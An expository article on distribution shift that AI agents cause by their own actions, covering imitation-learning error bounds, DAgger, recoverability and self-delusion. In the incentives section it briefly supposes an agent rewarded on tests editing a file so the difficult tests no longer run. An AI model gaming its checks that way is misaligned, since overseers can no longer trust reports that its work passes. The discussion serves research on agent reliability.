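# Distribution shift that AI agents cause by their own actions

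## How an agent changes the inputs it will receive

Distribution shift is a difference between the examples a machine-learning model learned from and the inputs it later works on. The familiar causes lie outside the model, such as the arrival of winter, a change in customers' habits or a new version of a software library. An AI agent can also cause distribution shift by its own actions. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic system as one built on a large language model that takes a high-level goal from a person, splits it into sub-tasks, and then repeatedly acts through tools, observes the results and updates its plan until it reaches the goal or a stopping condition. Each action therefore helps determine the next input, so one mistake can lead the agent into a situation that its training hardly covered, where another mistake may be more likely.

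### A broken configuration file

A coding agent is asked to add a timeout setting to a web service's configuration file. It adds the line with the wrong indentation, and when it starts the service, the parser stops with an error at line 12. A competent programmer would fix the indentation, but the agent deletes the whole block around line 12, which also held the database address. The next error is about a missing address, so the agent fills in a guess, and the service starts.

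The agent's observations are what it receives from outside, such as the file's contents and the error messages. Its actions are everything the model writes at each step, including both reasoning and tool calls. Its policy, here a trained language model, gives each possible next action a probability based on what the agent has seen so far. The trajectory is the full sequence of observations and actions in one run, and a history is the part up to a given moment. The training distribution describes how often each kind of history occurs in the data the model learned from. If that data comes mostly from runs in which skilled programmers edited such files correctly, a history with a self-made indentation error, a deleted block and a guessed address will hardly ever appear in it.

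### The probability of a trajectory

A short formula separates the agent's part in this from the environment's. Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Behavior Maps*, write w(x) for the probability of the task x, p₀(o₀ | x) for the probability of the first observation, and hₜ for the history before the action at step t. The policy contributes π(aₜ | hₜ), the probability of the action aₜ given that history. The environment contributes E(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ), the probability of the observation that comes back. The probability of a whole trajectory τ is the product

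P(τ) = w(x) · p₀(o₀ | x) · π(a₀ | h₀) · E(o₁ | h₀, a₀) · π(a₁ | h₁) · E(o₂ | h₁, a₁) · …

with one π and one E for every step. For two policies at work on the same tasks in the same environment, the ratio of their trajectory probabilities contains only the π terms. Everything else cancels.

As an invented example, suppose the programmers behind the training data get the indentation wrong in 1% of runs and the agent does in 10%. The parser rejects every badly indented file, whoever wrote it. After the parser error, the programmers delete the block in 5% of cases and the agent in 30%. Runs with a bad edit followed by a deletion then make up 0.05% of the training data and 3% of the agent's own runs. The agent's share is sixty times as large because it makes the bad edit ten times as often and then deletes the block six times as often.

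In self-induced shift, the environment's rules stay the same, but different histories occur because the agent's policy differs from the one that produced the training data. Imitation-learning theory addresses how fast errors can compound in this way. External novelty instead changes w(x), as when the task is of a new kind, or E, as when a new parser release rejects a setting that the old one accepted.

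The formula also explains why an agent's scores on somebody else's runs don't fully reveal its behaviour. Fujikawa and colleagues measure the gap between two agents by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For trajectories, it equals the sum, over steps, of the divergence between the two policies' action probabilities, averaged over the histories that the first agent reaches. Two policies could therefore agree on every history in the training data and still differ on histories that only one of them reaches. In practice, an estimate from fixed runs can still be decent. For eight models in ALFWorld, a text-based household environment, Fujikawa and colleagues found that an estimate from shared trajectories ranked the pairs of models almost as the direct measurement did (a rank correlation of 0.95), though it overstated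 the size of the divergence by a median factor of 7.5. However, the shared trajectories came from those same eight models, so they already covered the situations the models tend to reach, which favoured the estimate.

Researchers do not agree on the terminology. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) set out a similar ratio in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, with one factor for the dynamics and one for the policy. They note that a policy can choose actions in regions its dataset covers poorly even when the dynamics have not changed. But they reserve the term "distributional shift" for a change in one of the mechanisms that generate the interaction: the starting state, the way states turn into observations, the transition rules, the reward, or the technical implementation of the policy (compressing a model's weights, for example).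 Under that definition, the coding agent's problem is a gap in data coverage, not a distributional shift. Imitation-learning researchers call the same problem covariate shift. The difference is only in terminology, but a claim that a method is "robust to distribution shift" may concern only changes in these mechanisms or only gaps in coverage.

### When both causes are at work

In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) divide external novelty into changed user requests, changed tools, changed feedback and whole new domains. Their tests include a tool-call format that renames the field "arguments" to "args", a familiar tool whose new description forbids its use, and a tool that returns an empty value with no warning. They also point out that such changes are worse for an agent than for a classifier because the odd observation enters the agent's history and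 affects every later decision.

Self-induced and external shift therefore mix easily. Suppose this time that the agent indents the timeout line correctly, but a new parser release no longer accepts the setting's name. The error message is unfamiliar, and the agent again deletes the block, which leads to a "missing database address" error. That error would not have occurred with the old parser, or if the agent had made a better choice after the first error. Both causes were necessary, and there is no sensible way to assign a percentage of the error to each.

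A neighbouring field does use such a weight. Performative prediction studies models whose deployment changes the population they make predictions about, as when a published price forecast moves the price. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, argue that shift in these settings is "rarely purely endogenous" and write the data distribution at round t as

Dₜ(θ) = (1 − αₜ) · D(θ) + αₜ · Pₜ

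where D(θ) is the population's response to the deployed model θ, Pₜ is drift from outside, and αₜ sets their proportions. That works for a population, some of whose members react to the model while others change for their own reasons. It does not carry over to a single run, in which one and the same input can owe its existence to both.

In another borderline case, the agent provokes a change in the rules. For example, an administrator who sees the service restart ten times may lock the configuration file. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) calls this endogenous non-stationarity, meaning that the deployed policy changes the transition rules or rewards through the strategic responses of other actors. The agent caused the lock, but the E terms have changed, so the case falls outside self-induced shift in the narrow sense.

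### Context, tool outputs and the changed world

An agent's past actions affect its future inputs through three routes. These usually operate together, but one can be blocked while the others remain.

Accumulated context is the text from earlier steps that remains in the agent's input. The coding agent's bad edit and any notes it wrote about the parser error stay there at every later step. Restoring the original file from a backup would not remove them from the context.

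An agent can change the inputs it receives without changing any files, because tool outputs depend on what it asks for. If it searches the wrong folder for a database address, it gets back irrelevant text, when a different query would have returned something else.

An agent's actions also change its environment, for example by leaving a deleted block or a guessed address. These changes remain after the agent's context is cleared, so a new agent with an empty history would encounter them too. *SWE-Milestone* (2026), a benchmark in which agents develop a codebase over a series of milestones, found that a single early mistake can cause test failures across dozens of later milestones.

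The formula implicitly allows for this last route. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) models the environment as a partially observable Markov decision process. The environment has a true state, such as the contents of a database, which the agent never sees directly and knows only through observations. A fixed transition rule determines the next state from the current state and the action. The response term E can therefore depend on an edit made twenty steps earlier, because the edit changed the state, even though the rules stayed the same.

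In *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested whether inputs drift in this way for coding agents trained to imitate a stronger "expert" model. They generated 50 runs for each model on ten bug-fixing problems, used an embedding model to convert the history at every turn into a vector, and measured the distance between the students' vectors and the expert's. The distance dipped slightly until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then kept rising. Random subsets of the expert's own runs stayed close to each other, so the growth is not just sampling noise. This is decent evidence that the histories diverge, but weaker evidence of harm, because the distance also reflects differences in style and harmless differences in approach, and does not separate the three routes.

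### Record and world

Suppose the database address that the agent guessed in the example was wrong. The agent's transcript shows the deletion and the guess, but no reply in it reports a wrong address, and the service's successful start suggests that all is well. The file on disk still holds the error. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the record from the world. The record is everything the agent is shown: the task, its own past actions, the replies to them (which the paper calls receipts) and its reasoning in between. The world is the actual state those actions produced, such as database rows, stored values and files on disk. The record describes the world, but "nothing enforces that the description is correct."

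When engineers resume an agent's training run after a crash, the logged text alone does not determine what the agent's next command will return. *Belayer* (2026), a system for resuming such runs, must therefore save the file system and the running processes along with the text.

An agent's record can stop matching its environment at several points. Sometimes the environment's reply is uninformative. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent's command to enter a code repository failed without any output. The agent continued as if the command had worked and built an entire website in the wrong directory before the version-control program reported, at step 23, that there was no repository there. In another of the paper's cases, the reply was accurate but the agent misread it. The message "sudo: not found" meant only that a program for running commands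 as administrator was not installed, but the agent wrote in its next message that it lacked privileges. That false statement remained in the record for every later step, and the run ended with a shared folder in the wrong place.

A tool's reply can mislead an agent even when it is true. On AgentCE-Bench, where agents look up values with tools and commit them to the squares of a plan, Pakhomov and colleagues counted 1,074 runs out of 1,350 in which the agent declared the task done. In 393 of these, the plan contained a wrong value that a receipt had accurately confirmed as set. On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday applications, they found no comparable mismatch, since all 72 writes with a success receipt had taken effect in the database. How often the record differs from the actual state clearly depends on the environment, but the two counts also measure slightly different things, because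 the AppWorld count checks whether a write happened and not whether it was the right write.

A record that was correct when the agent made it can also become wrong later because something other than the agent changes the environment. *GLOVE* (2026) studies this problem in agents with a memory of past interactions, when the environment no longer responds as that memory implies.

### The wider idea, and the question of incentive

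Self-induced shift within a single agent run is a narrow case of auto-induced distributional shift. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) introduced this term in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* for any change in the distribution of an algorithm's inputs that the algorithm itself causes. Their main example is a news recommender whose choices drive some readers away and change the interests of others. Their counterexample is a crash-prediction system that learned from summer data and is then used on snowy roads, since the system didn't cause the snow. The shift within an agent run happens over a few dozen steps with fixed rules and doesn't require a population of users.

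Krueger and colleagues stress that such shift is not bad in itself. A good collision-warning system changes its own data by preventing collisions, and in reinforcement learning the goal is to reach better states. They also distinguish covariate shift, a change in which inputs occur, from concept shift, a change in the right output for a given input. The coding agent's unfamiliar histories are covariate shift. When the record doesn't show damage in the world, the shift is arguably closer to concept shift, because the right next action has changed while the reassuring transcript has stayed the same.

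A system can cause a shift without having an incentive to do so. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *present* if the behaviour would improve performance, *revealed* if the learner would come to perform it more often than chance given enough capacity and training, and *pursued* if the learner actually does it. They tested this with a toy problem in which a learner predicts two numbers, both zero on average, so the best immediate answer is zero for each. But a prediction above 0.5 for one of them removes the random variation of the other in the next round, which lowers accuracy now and raises it later. Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent kept to the best immediate answer. Adding population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst with copies of the best, could make the learners exploit the shift heavily, even though the performance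 measure was the same.

The agent that broke its configuration file changed its own later inputs by mistake. It had no incentive to do so, since the change only lowered its chance of success. An agent whose reward falls when tests fail would have an incentive to change its later inputs by editing the file so that the difficult tests no longer run.

### Novelty detectors

A novelty detector, or out-of-distribution detector, scores how much each input differs from some reference data and flags the input when the score exceeds a threshold. As Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) describe in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, it can flag an ordinary input, which is a false alarm, or miss a novel one. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms and more misses. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) point out in *The Signal in the Noise* that ordinary data is enough to fix a tolerable rate of false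 alarms, so setting the threshold does not require examples of novel inputs. An agent needs a low rate because false alarms accumulate over its many steps. If each step had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 39% of ordinary 50-step runs would set off at least one. The true figure could be quite different, because each input repeats most of the one before and the steps are therefore not independent. For the same reason, guarantees that assume independent test inputs do not carry over directly. The score measures only unfamiliarity, and whether a detector can also find the cause is a separate question.

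## What imitation-learning theory proves about compounding error

The simplest model of a long run contains no distribution shift at all. Suppose that an agent gets each step right with the same probability p, whatever happened before, and that a single wrong step ruins the task. It then completes n steps with probability pⁿ. Setting pⁿ equal to a success rate s and solving for n gives the horizon, the length of task that the agent completes at that rate:

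n = ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent that gets each step right with probability p = 0.99 has about an even chance of completing 69 steps, and one with p = 0.999 has about an even chance of completing 693. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) derive the formula behind these figures by assuming that steps are independent and equally accurate, and that the agent never corrects a mistake. The AI researcher Yann LeCun made similar assumptions in a 2023 argument. Sinha and colleagues use the formula only as an illustration, and their own experiments contradict the assumption of constant accuracy.

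Under the no-correction assumption, the first mistake ruins the task, so making a second mistake more likely doesn't change the success rate. Compounding error can lower a score only when each mistake removes only part of the score or when the agent could still have recovered. Recovery also lengthens the horizon. An agent that errs on 1% of steps but promptly repairs nine out of ten errors has an effective error rate of 0.1%, which raises its horizon from 69 steps to 693.

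*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) contains a different objection, about tokens, the word pieces from which a language model builds its text. Only a few "key" tokens carry the long-range logic of a text, the argument goes, and the rest are nearly always right. With k key tokens among n,

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ · (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where e_key and e_non are the two error rates. Take 1,000 tokens, 20 of them key tokens with an error rate of 1%, and an error rate of 0.001% for the others. The text is then correct with probability 81%. Having two rates isn't what helps here, since a single rate equal to their average gives the same 81%. The gain comes from the paper's further claim that k grows more slowly than n. If doubling the text adds only two key tokens, the probability falls to 79%, whereas a constant average rate would take it down to 66%. Whether the number of decisive steps in an agent's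 run levels off in the same way is an empirical question.

### The quadratic bound

Imitation-learning theory does not assume a constant error rate. In behaviour cloning, the simplest imitation-learning method, a policy learns from recordings of an expert's runs to predict the expert's next action. The policy's measured error rate therefore applies only to states the expert reaches. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that, because mistakes can lead the policy to other states, its total loss can grow with the square of the number of steps.

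Let a run have T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let ε be the average rate at which the policy disagrees with the expert on states the expert visits. After the first disagreement, the policy may be in a state that no recording covers, where its behaviour is unknown. The analysis therefore assumes the maximum cost of 1 for the step of that disagreement and every later step.

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, write out the sum. The first error comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹, and it costs T − t + 1 steps. The expected extra cost is therefore

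Tε + (T − 1)ε(1 − ε) + (T − 2)ε(1 − ε)² + … + ε(1 − ε)ᵀ⁻¹

which is never more than T²ε. For ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the sum is about 4.9. If each error cost only its own step, the expected cost would be Tε = 0.1. Doubling the run to 200 steps raises the sum to 18.8, almost four times as much.

The bound for the same example is T²ε = 10, about twice the sum, because the sum spreads the errors evenly over the run. Since ε is an average, the errors could instead all occur on the first step. A policy that chose wrongly there in 10% of runs and agreed with the expert everywhere else would still average 0.001 errors per step. Each run with that error would have a cost of 100, so the expected cost would be exactly 10.

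The quadratic bound applies to a loss that adds up over time, such as the time a car spends off the road. A coding task that either passes its tests or fails has a total loss of at most 1. The same reasoning then shows that the cloned policy fails at most Tε more often than the expert, which is 10% in the example. The constant-error formula gives 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ = 9.5%, so for pass-or-fail tasks the theory's worst case is hardly worse than the simple baseline with the same error rate. Even so, a low error rate per step can still allow frequent failures when a task has thousands of steps.

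### DAgger and recoverability

A natural remedy is to train the policy on the states that it reaches itself. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, turned this idea into an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. The expert performs the task, and a first policy learns from those runs.
2. The current policy performs the task, which produces a list of the states it reached.
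3. The expert labels each of these states with the action it would have taken there.
4. A new policy learns from all the labelled states collected so far, old and new.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for a set number of rounds, and the researchers keep the policy that does best in validation.

The expert can also choose a fraction of the actions during data collection, which is useful in early rounds because a poor policy reaches states that a better one never will. For the coding agent that indented its configuration file wrongly, a programmer in step 3 would see the history, including the parser error, and give "fix the indentation" as the label.

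The guarantee depends on u, which Ross and colleagues define as the largest increase in total cost that can result when the policy takes one wrong action and the expert makes every decision after that. If ε is now the policy's error rate on the states it visits itself, the policy's total cost exceeds the expert's by at most uTε.

The proof compares a sequence of runs. In the first, the policy acts throughout. In the second, the expert takes over for the last step, in the third for the last two, and so on until the expert acts throughout. Consecutive runs differ only in whether the policy or the expert acts at one particular step. If the policy chooses a different action from the expert at that step, the total loss increases by at most u, because the expert handles the remaining steps. If the probability of such a difference averages ε over the T steps, the policy's expected total loss exceeds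 the expert's by at most uTε.

With u = 2, the example with ε = 0.001 and T = 100 has a bound of 0.2 for DAgger, compared with 10 for behaviour cloning. This comparison somewhat overstates DAgger's advantage because it assumes the same error rate on the policy's own states as on the expert's. The policy's own states are more varied and may be harder to learn. If the error rate on them were 0.02, DAgger's bound would be 4. DAgger also needs a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, and an expert willing to label every state in every round.

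If one wrong action can spoil the rest of the run, u is about T and the bound is again T²ε. The harder it is to recover from a mistake, the larger u is. It depends on the environment and the expert, not on the learner. Bad indentation has a small u because a programmer can fix it with one more edit. If the agent deletes the only copy of a database address, u is large because even a perfect programmer can't restore it.

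Because u is a maximum, a single irreversible action is enough to make it large. *How to Guide Your Learner* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) points out that a small u is often unrealistic where some actions are dangerous. In its method, the expert takes control during training only when the learner's action would do more harm than a threshold p. The resulting bound is pT + δεT², where δ is how often such harmful actions come up. The quadratic term remains, but it hardly matters if these actions are rare. This bound arguably describes software work better than a single worst-case number does, since only a few commands are harmful.

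### When querying the expert cannot help

Rajaraman and colleagues asked whether the quadratic growth comes from behaviour cloning or from the problem itself. For an environment with S states and a learner given N expert runs, they proved that every learner falls short of the expert by an amount of order S·T²/N in the worst case, even if it can instead act for N runs and question the expert along the way, as in DAgger. When the expert is deterministic, plain behaviour cloning achieves this rate.

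A learner in a state it never met during training doesn't know what the expert would do or where each action leads, so it has to guess. Rajaraman and colleagues construct an environment in which a wrong guess loses the reward for the rest of the run. In that environment u is about T, so DAgger's guarantee is no better than behaviour cloning's. A learner that knows the environment's transition rules can do better, with a loss of order S·T^1.5/N when the expert is deterministic.

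They also note that in Ross and Bagnell's example, where loss grows quadratically with T, behaviour cloning would have no loss after training on a single expert run. These results don't conflict, because T²ε is the damage a given error rate can do, while S·T²/N concerns how much data a learner needs to reduce that damage.

### When behaviour cloning does not get worse with length

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, reached a conclusion that looks like the opposite. They studied behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy at each step by the logarithm of 1 divided by the probability it gave to the expert's action. Language models learn to predict text with this same loss. For a deterministic expert, they proved that with probability at least 1 − δ (here a permitted chance of failure),

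J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

where J is the expected total reward, π* the expert, π̂ the learned policy, R the largest possible total reward, |Π| the number of candidate policies and n the number of expert runs. The length T does not appear. With a million candidate policies, 1,000 expert runs, R = 1 and δ = 0.05, the learned policy's success rate is at most 14 percentage points below the expert's, whether a run has ten steps or ten thousand.

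The proof by Foster and colleagues works because it directly bounds the share of runs that contain a disagreement, instead of the share of wrong steps. Suppose the cloned policy disagrees with the expert on 0.1% of the steps in recorded 100-step runs. If each disagreement falls in a different run, 10% of the runs contain one. If the disagreements fill a few runs completely, only 0.1% of the runs contain any. The per-step average is the same in both cases, so the older bound has to allow for 10%. The newer bound avoids this because minimising the log loss amounts to fitting the probabilities of whole trajectories. The guaranteed accuracy of that fit depends on n but not on T.

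There is also no penalty for moving from the expert's states to the learner's, because the learner and a deterministic expert are in the same states until they first disagree. The share of runs with at least one disagreement is therefore the same whichever of them is acting. The theorem limits only this share, so what happens after the first disagreement can still be as bad as before.

The result depends on three conditions:

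- The candidate policies must include the expert, a condition called realizability.
- Their complexity, log |Π|, must not grow with T. This is reasonable when the same parameters choose the action at every step, as in a transformer, the usual architecture for language models. A separate policy for every step would add a factor of T.
- The total reward R must stay fixed. If every step can earn a reward of 1, then R = T and the loss grows linearly with length.

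Without parameter sharing and with a reward at every step, both factors of T return, so the loss is again quadratic in T. Rajaraman and colleagues proved their lower bound in this setting, so the two results agree. With a stochastic expert, the loss shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√n, but for a fixed R it still does not depend on T.

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by training imitators with the same architecture as the expert, which makes realizability hold. In Walker2d, a simulated walking task, and in the Atari game Beamrider, the gap to the expert did not widen with longer runs, and in Beamrider it narrowed slightly. The gap did grow in a task where a small language model had to close brackets in the right order. They attribute this to the second condition, because longer bracket sequences need a more complex policy, and the size of the expert network's weights grew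 with sequence length. So "independent of length" applies to doing the same thing for longer, but not to tasks that get harder as they get longer, as many agent tasks do.

Under these conditions, no method that queries the expert can improve on the rate for every set of policies, even if u = 1. Querying can still help in particular cases. In one constructed example, the expert's first move is very hard to imitate but any mistake is easy to correct on the second move, so a learner that can practise the correction needs far less data. The comparison also depends on how data is counted. Foster and colleagues count whole runs, but *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) counts labelled states and proves that a variant of DAgger beats behaviour cloning when mistakes are easy to recover from.

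### Exponential growth with continuous actions

The results so far require that the learner can match the expert's action exactly, as a policy that picks from a finite list can. A controller that outputs an angle or a force will always be slightly off, so every run contains a disagreement from the first step, and counting the runs that contain one is useless.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that the error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, T, when actions are continuous. This can happen even when disturbances to the system die out by themselves and the expert is smooth and deterministic. In some problems, if the imitator is also smooth and deterministic, its error when it acts is exponentially larger than its error on the expert's data. This holds for any algorithm that learns only from expert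 data.

The argument uses two systems, each with its own expert. Each expert keeps its own system stable but would destabilise the other, and the recordings aren't enough to determine which system the learner faces. Outputting zero would be safe in both systems but would imitate either expert poorly. Any smooth policy that imitates well therefore destabilises one of the two systems, where small deviations multiply at every step. In a simulation of such a system, outputting zero or random noise led to larger errors than the learned policies at first, but to smaller errors than all of them by the end.

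Simchowitz and colleagues also explain that error need not grow exponentially if the expert's data is spread widely enough around its usual path, or if the policy is of a more complex kind, such as action chunking, in which a robot commits to several actions at a time. If the system itself is unstable, however, no method that learns from expert recordings alone can avoid exponential growth in the worst case.

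*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) gives a theorem in which cloning error compounds as 2ᵀ and chunking reduces that growth. In the same setting, a policy that decides at every step from an older state achieves exactly the same reduction, which casts doubt on the idea that chunking works simply because the robot makes fewer decisions.

A language agent chooses tokens from a finite vocabulary, so the exponential result does not apply to it directly. This difference is a good reason not to cite robotics findings as evidence about text agents, or vice versa.

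### Results for language models

Predicting the next token is behaviour cloning with the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. Ross and colleagues cite a 2006 example from Kääriäinen that shows the quadratic effect in this setting. A predictor is trained with the correct previous output as its input but later runs on its own outputs. With an error rate of 0.001, Ross and colleagues' formula gives about 4.7 expected mistakes in 100 outputs, compared with 0.1 if the mistakes were independent.

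Foster and colleagues' theorem would remove this dependence on length if the model could represent the process that produced its training text. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when it can't, which is called misspecification. The paper measures error by the squared Hellinger distance between the model's distribution over whole texts and the true one, which is zero when the two are identical. In some cases, the best available model has a squared distance of ε², but next-token training produces one whose squared distance is of order ε²T, where T is the length of the text in tokens. If the best model is at 0.0001, the trained one could be at around 0.1 for texts of 1,000 tokens, ignoring constant factors.

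Rohatgi and colleagues show that a known statistical estimator avoids the growth, so the data contain enough information, but the estimator is impractical to compute. Any training objective that adds up a separate loss for each token, including the objectives in online methods such as DAgger, has a worst-case factor of at least order T. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, they also prove that no efficient algorithm can reduce the factor very far, even for a simplified family of models. More computation can reduce it to a limited extent, at least when there are only two possible tokens.

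Misspecification is common in practice. It occurs when a small model imitates a large one, or when the expert knows something the learner can't see. For example, a programmer may type in the address of a database from memory. A model trained on a recording of this can't work out the address from what it sees, so it learns to type in one that looks right. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) provides some experimental evidence that misspecification matters. In problems where the agent sees only part of the state, the performance of behaviour cloning depended strongly on the length of the run, while DAgger's depended on it less. Foster and colleagues had found little such dependence in similar tasks when the learner could represent the expert, so the paper suggests that misspecification is a more likely cause of error growing with length than a shortage of data.

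Mistakes by the expert create a separate problem. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) assume that at each step the expert's action comes from a good policy with probability 1 − η and from a noise distribution with probability η. The learner has to do as well as the good policy. If it learns only from recordings, the number of runs it needs grows in proportion to (1 − η)⁻ᵀ in the worst case, where T is the number of steps in a run. Intuitively, this is because only a fraction (1 − η)ᵀ of the recorded runs are free of noise, and the others may never show what the good policy would do late in a clean run. At η = 0.05 and T = 100, this fraction is about 0.6%.

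If the learner acts for itself and asks the noisy expert about each state it reaches, the requirement grows only polynomially with T. Under further conditions on the noise, it doesn't grow at all. This is a form of on-policy distillation, in which a student model generates responses and a teacher's next-token probabilities supervise them (*Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation*, 2026). Sriraman and colleagues add that the student should always choose its most likely token while generating, so that random sampling doesn't add further errors.

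They tried this on two tasks. In the first, small transformers added 31 numbers modulo 7, writing out the intermediate results. With a noise-free teacher, most methods worked and behaviour cloning learned fastest. With a teacher that had a 0.2 probability at each token of switching permanently to noise, their variant reached perfect accuracy, while behaviour cloning and standard on-policy distillation had learned nothing after more than a million interactions.

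The second task was GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a 1-billion-parameter teacher and a 270-million-parameter student. All the on-policy methods beat behaviour cloning even with the clean teacher, which fits the idea that a student too small to represent its teacher benefits from training on its own text. Although the noisy teacher solved none of the problems, one version of the new method still learned something from it. These experiments support the direction of the theory, but the noise was extreme and neither task involved an environment the model could damage.

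### What carries over to language agents

A lower bound proves that some environment exists in which a learner must do badly, but that is no reason to think a code repository or a booking system is such an environment. An upper bound such as T²ε limits the damage but doesn't predict it. In the running example, the worst case is 10 and the case with u = 2 is 0.2, a fifty-fold difference that comes entirely from how easily the agent can recover from a mistake in that environment. A curve of agent failures against task length therefore can't confirm the quadratic bound by bending upwards or refute it by staying flat.

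Most of these theorems also concern policies that learned only from an expert. Developers now also train many agents by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model's policy using a reward for the outcome of its actions. Such an agent has trained on histories that contain its own mistakes, so its training is no longer limited to the expert's states. Disagreement with an expert also becomes a poor measure of error, because the agent may have found another action that works just as well. The agent can still reach unfamiliar histories, for example when a task is much longer than those in training, but we can't use the bounds for behaviour cloning to predict how often this happens or how much it harms performance. DAgger's idea of learning from one's own states carries over to language agents, but its guarantee depends on u, which nobody can determine just from a model or a benchmark's name.

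Recoverability therefore has to be measured. An agent that works on a copy of a repository with version control can undo almost anything, while one that sends emails or makes payments can't. *Recoverability Has a Law* (Vuddanti and Chittiprolu, 2026) proposes a measure for agents that use tools, called Expected Recovery Regret. It is the gap between an agent's way of recovering from failed tool calls and the best possible way, and it is estimated from a directly observable efficiency score. On four benchmarks, the estimates were within 0.05, on a normalised scale, of the regret in repeated simulated runs. This result is encouraging, but a failed tool call is often an outside event, and an agent may recover from it more easily than from its own bad decision, which it may not recognise as a mistake.

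This measure also differs from u in who does the recovering. Under the definition of u, the expert takes over after the wrong action, so u describes what is still possible in the environment. An agent has to recover using the same policy that made the mistake, with the mistake still in its context. If one edit would fully repair the configuration file, u is small, but the agent may still fail to make that edit. A repair also doesn't return the agent to its earlier state, since in Rohatgi and colleagues' formal model of text generation each new state is the old state plus one more token.

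## Why a model can treat its own past actions as evidence

A model trained to imitate recordings of programmers learns to type a plausible database address where they typed one from memory. It also learns to carry on as if the address in the file were correct, because in the recordings it nearly always was. This is a mistake when the model has only guessed the address, but the guess looks the same in the record as an address a programmer knew. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this error self-delusion and traces it to the difference between observing an action and choosing one.

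### The two doors

Their example has two boxes and an expert who is always right, but the arithmetic is clearer if the expert is occasionally wrong. In this version, a prize is equally likely to be behind door A or door B. Experts get a tip about where it is and pick the right door 95% of the time. A model learns from recordings that include their picks and the results but not the tips.

For someone watching an expert, a pick of A is good evidence. By Bayes' rule,

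P(prize behind A | expert picks A) = (0.5 · 0.95) / (0.5 · 0.95 + 0.5 · 0.05) = 0.95

Now the model takes the expert's place. It has no tip, so it picks each door with probability one half, and this time it picks A. Because the pick was random, the probability that the prize is behind A is still 50%. But in the recordings a prize followed 95% of picks, so the model puts the probability at 95%. Suppose it has to pick again before the door opens, and that experts who picked twice had an independent 5% chance of a slip each time. The model now picks A again with probability 90.5%. If it does, its estimate rises to 0.9025 / 0.905, or 99.7%, even though it has received no information about where the prize is.

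Let θ stand for the prize's location and a for the pick. The two ways of updating are

conditioning: P(θ | a) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ)

intervening: P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ)

The notation do(a), from the theory of causality, means that something other than the expert's knowledge fixed the action a. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) points out that conditioning on a and intervening with do(a) differ only in the factor P(a | θ), which intervening drops. This factor is the evidence an action gives about θ when whoever chose it knew θ. Both methods still count the action's result as evidence, so an agent that treats its own actions as interventions can learn from what they cause but not from having chosen them.

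More recordings wouldn't help, because the model already predicts experts perfectly. Foster and colleagues' guarantee for behaviour cloning doesn't apply either, because no policy without the tip can match an expert who has it. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives an example for language models. A model guesses "Maxwell" when asked who wrote a research paper. It then continues a text that names Maxwell as the author, and people who write such texts usually know who the author is.

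### Three older findings

Engineers who trained driving policies met a related problem much earlier. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) lists reports, going back to 2006, that policies often drove worse when they saw several past camera frames instead of one, even though the extra frames show speed and should help. Researchers have called this the inertia problem, causal confusion and the copycat problem. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) gives two conditions for it: the expert's successive actions are strongly correlated, and the policy can easily recover them from its input. For example, a policy that always repeats the previous action is right at every frame but one in a recording of a car that waits at a red light and then drives off, but it would never start moving if it controlled the car itself.

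A network can infer past actions from the frames, so deleting those actions from the input isn't enough to stop it from relying on them. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) describes a remedy that hides the car's past positions in half of the training examples, so that the network has to use other cues.

In text generation, the mismatch in Kääriäinen's example, where a model trained on correct text has to continue its own, is called exposure bias. In separate papers in the mid-2010s, Bengio and colleagues and Ranzato and colleagues argued that it would cause errors to build up along a text. Later measurements differ on how much this matters. Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, analysed generation as imitation learning and found that errors accumulate and lower the quality of the text. They also found that perplexity, the usual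 score for next-word prediction, does not capture this.

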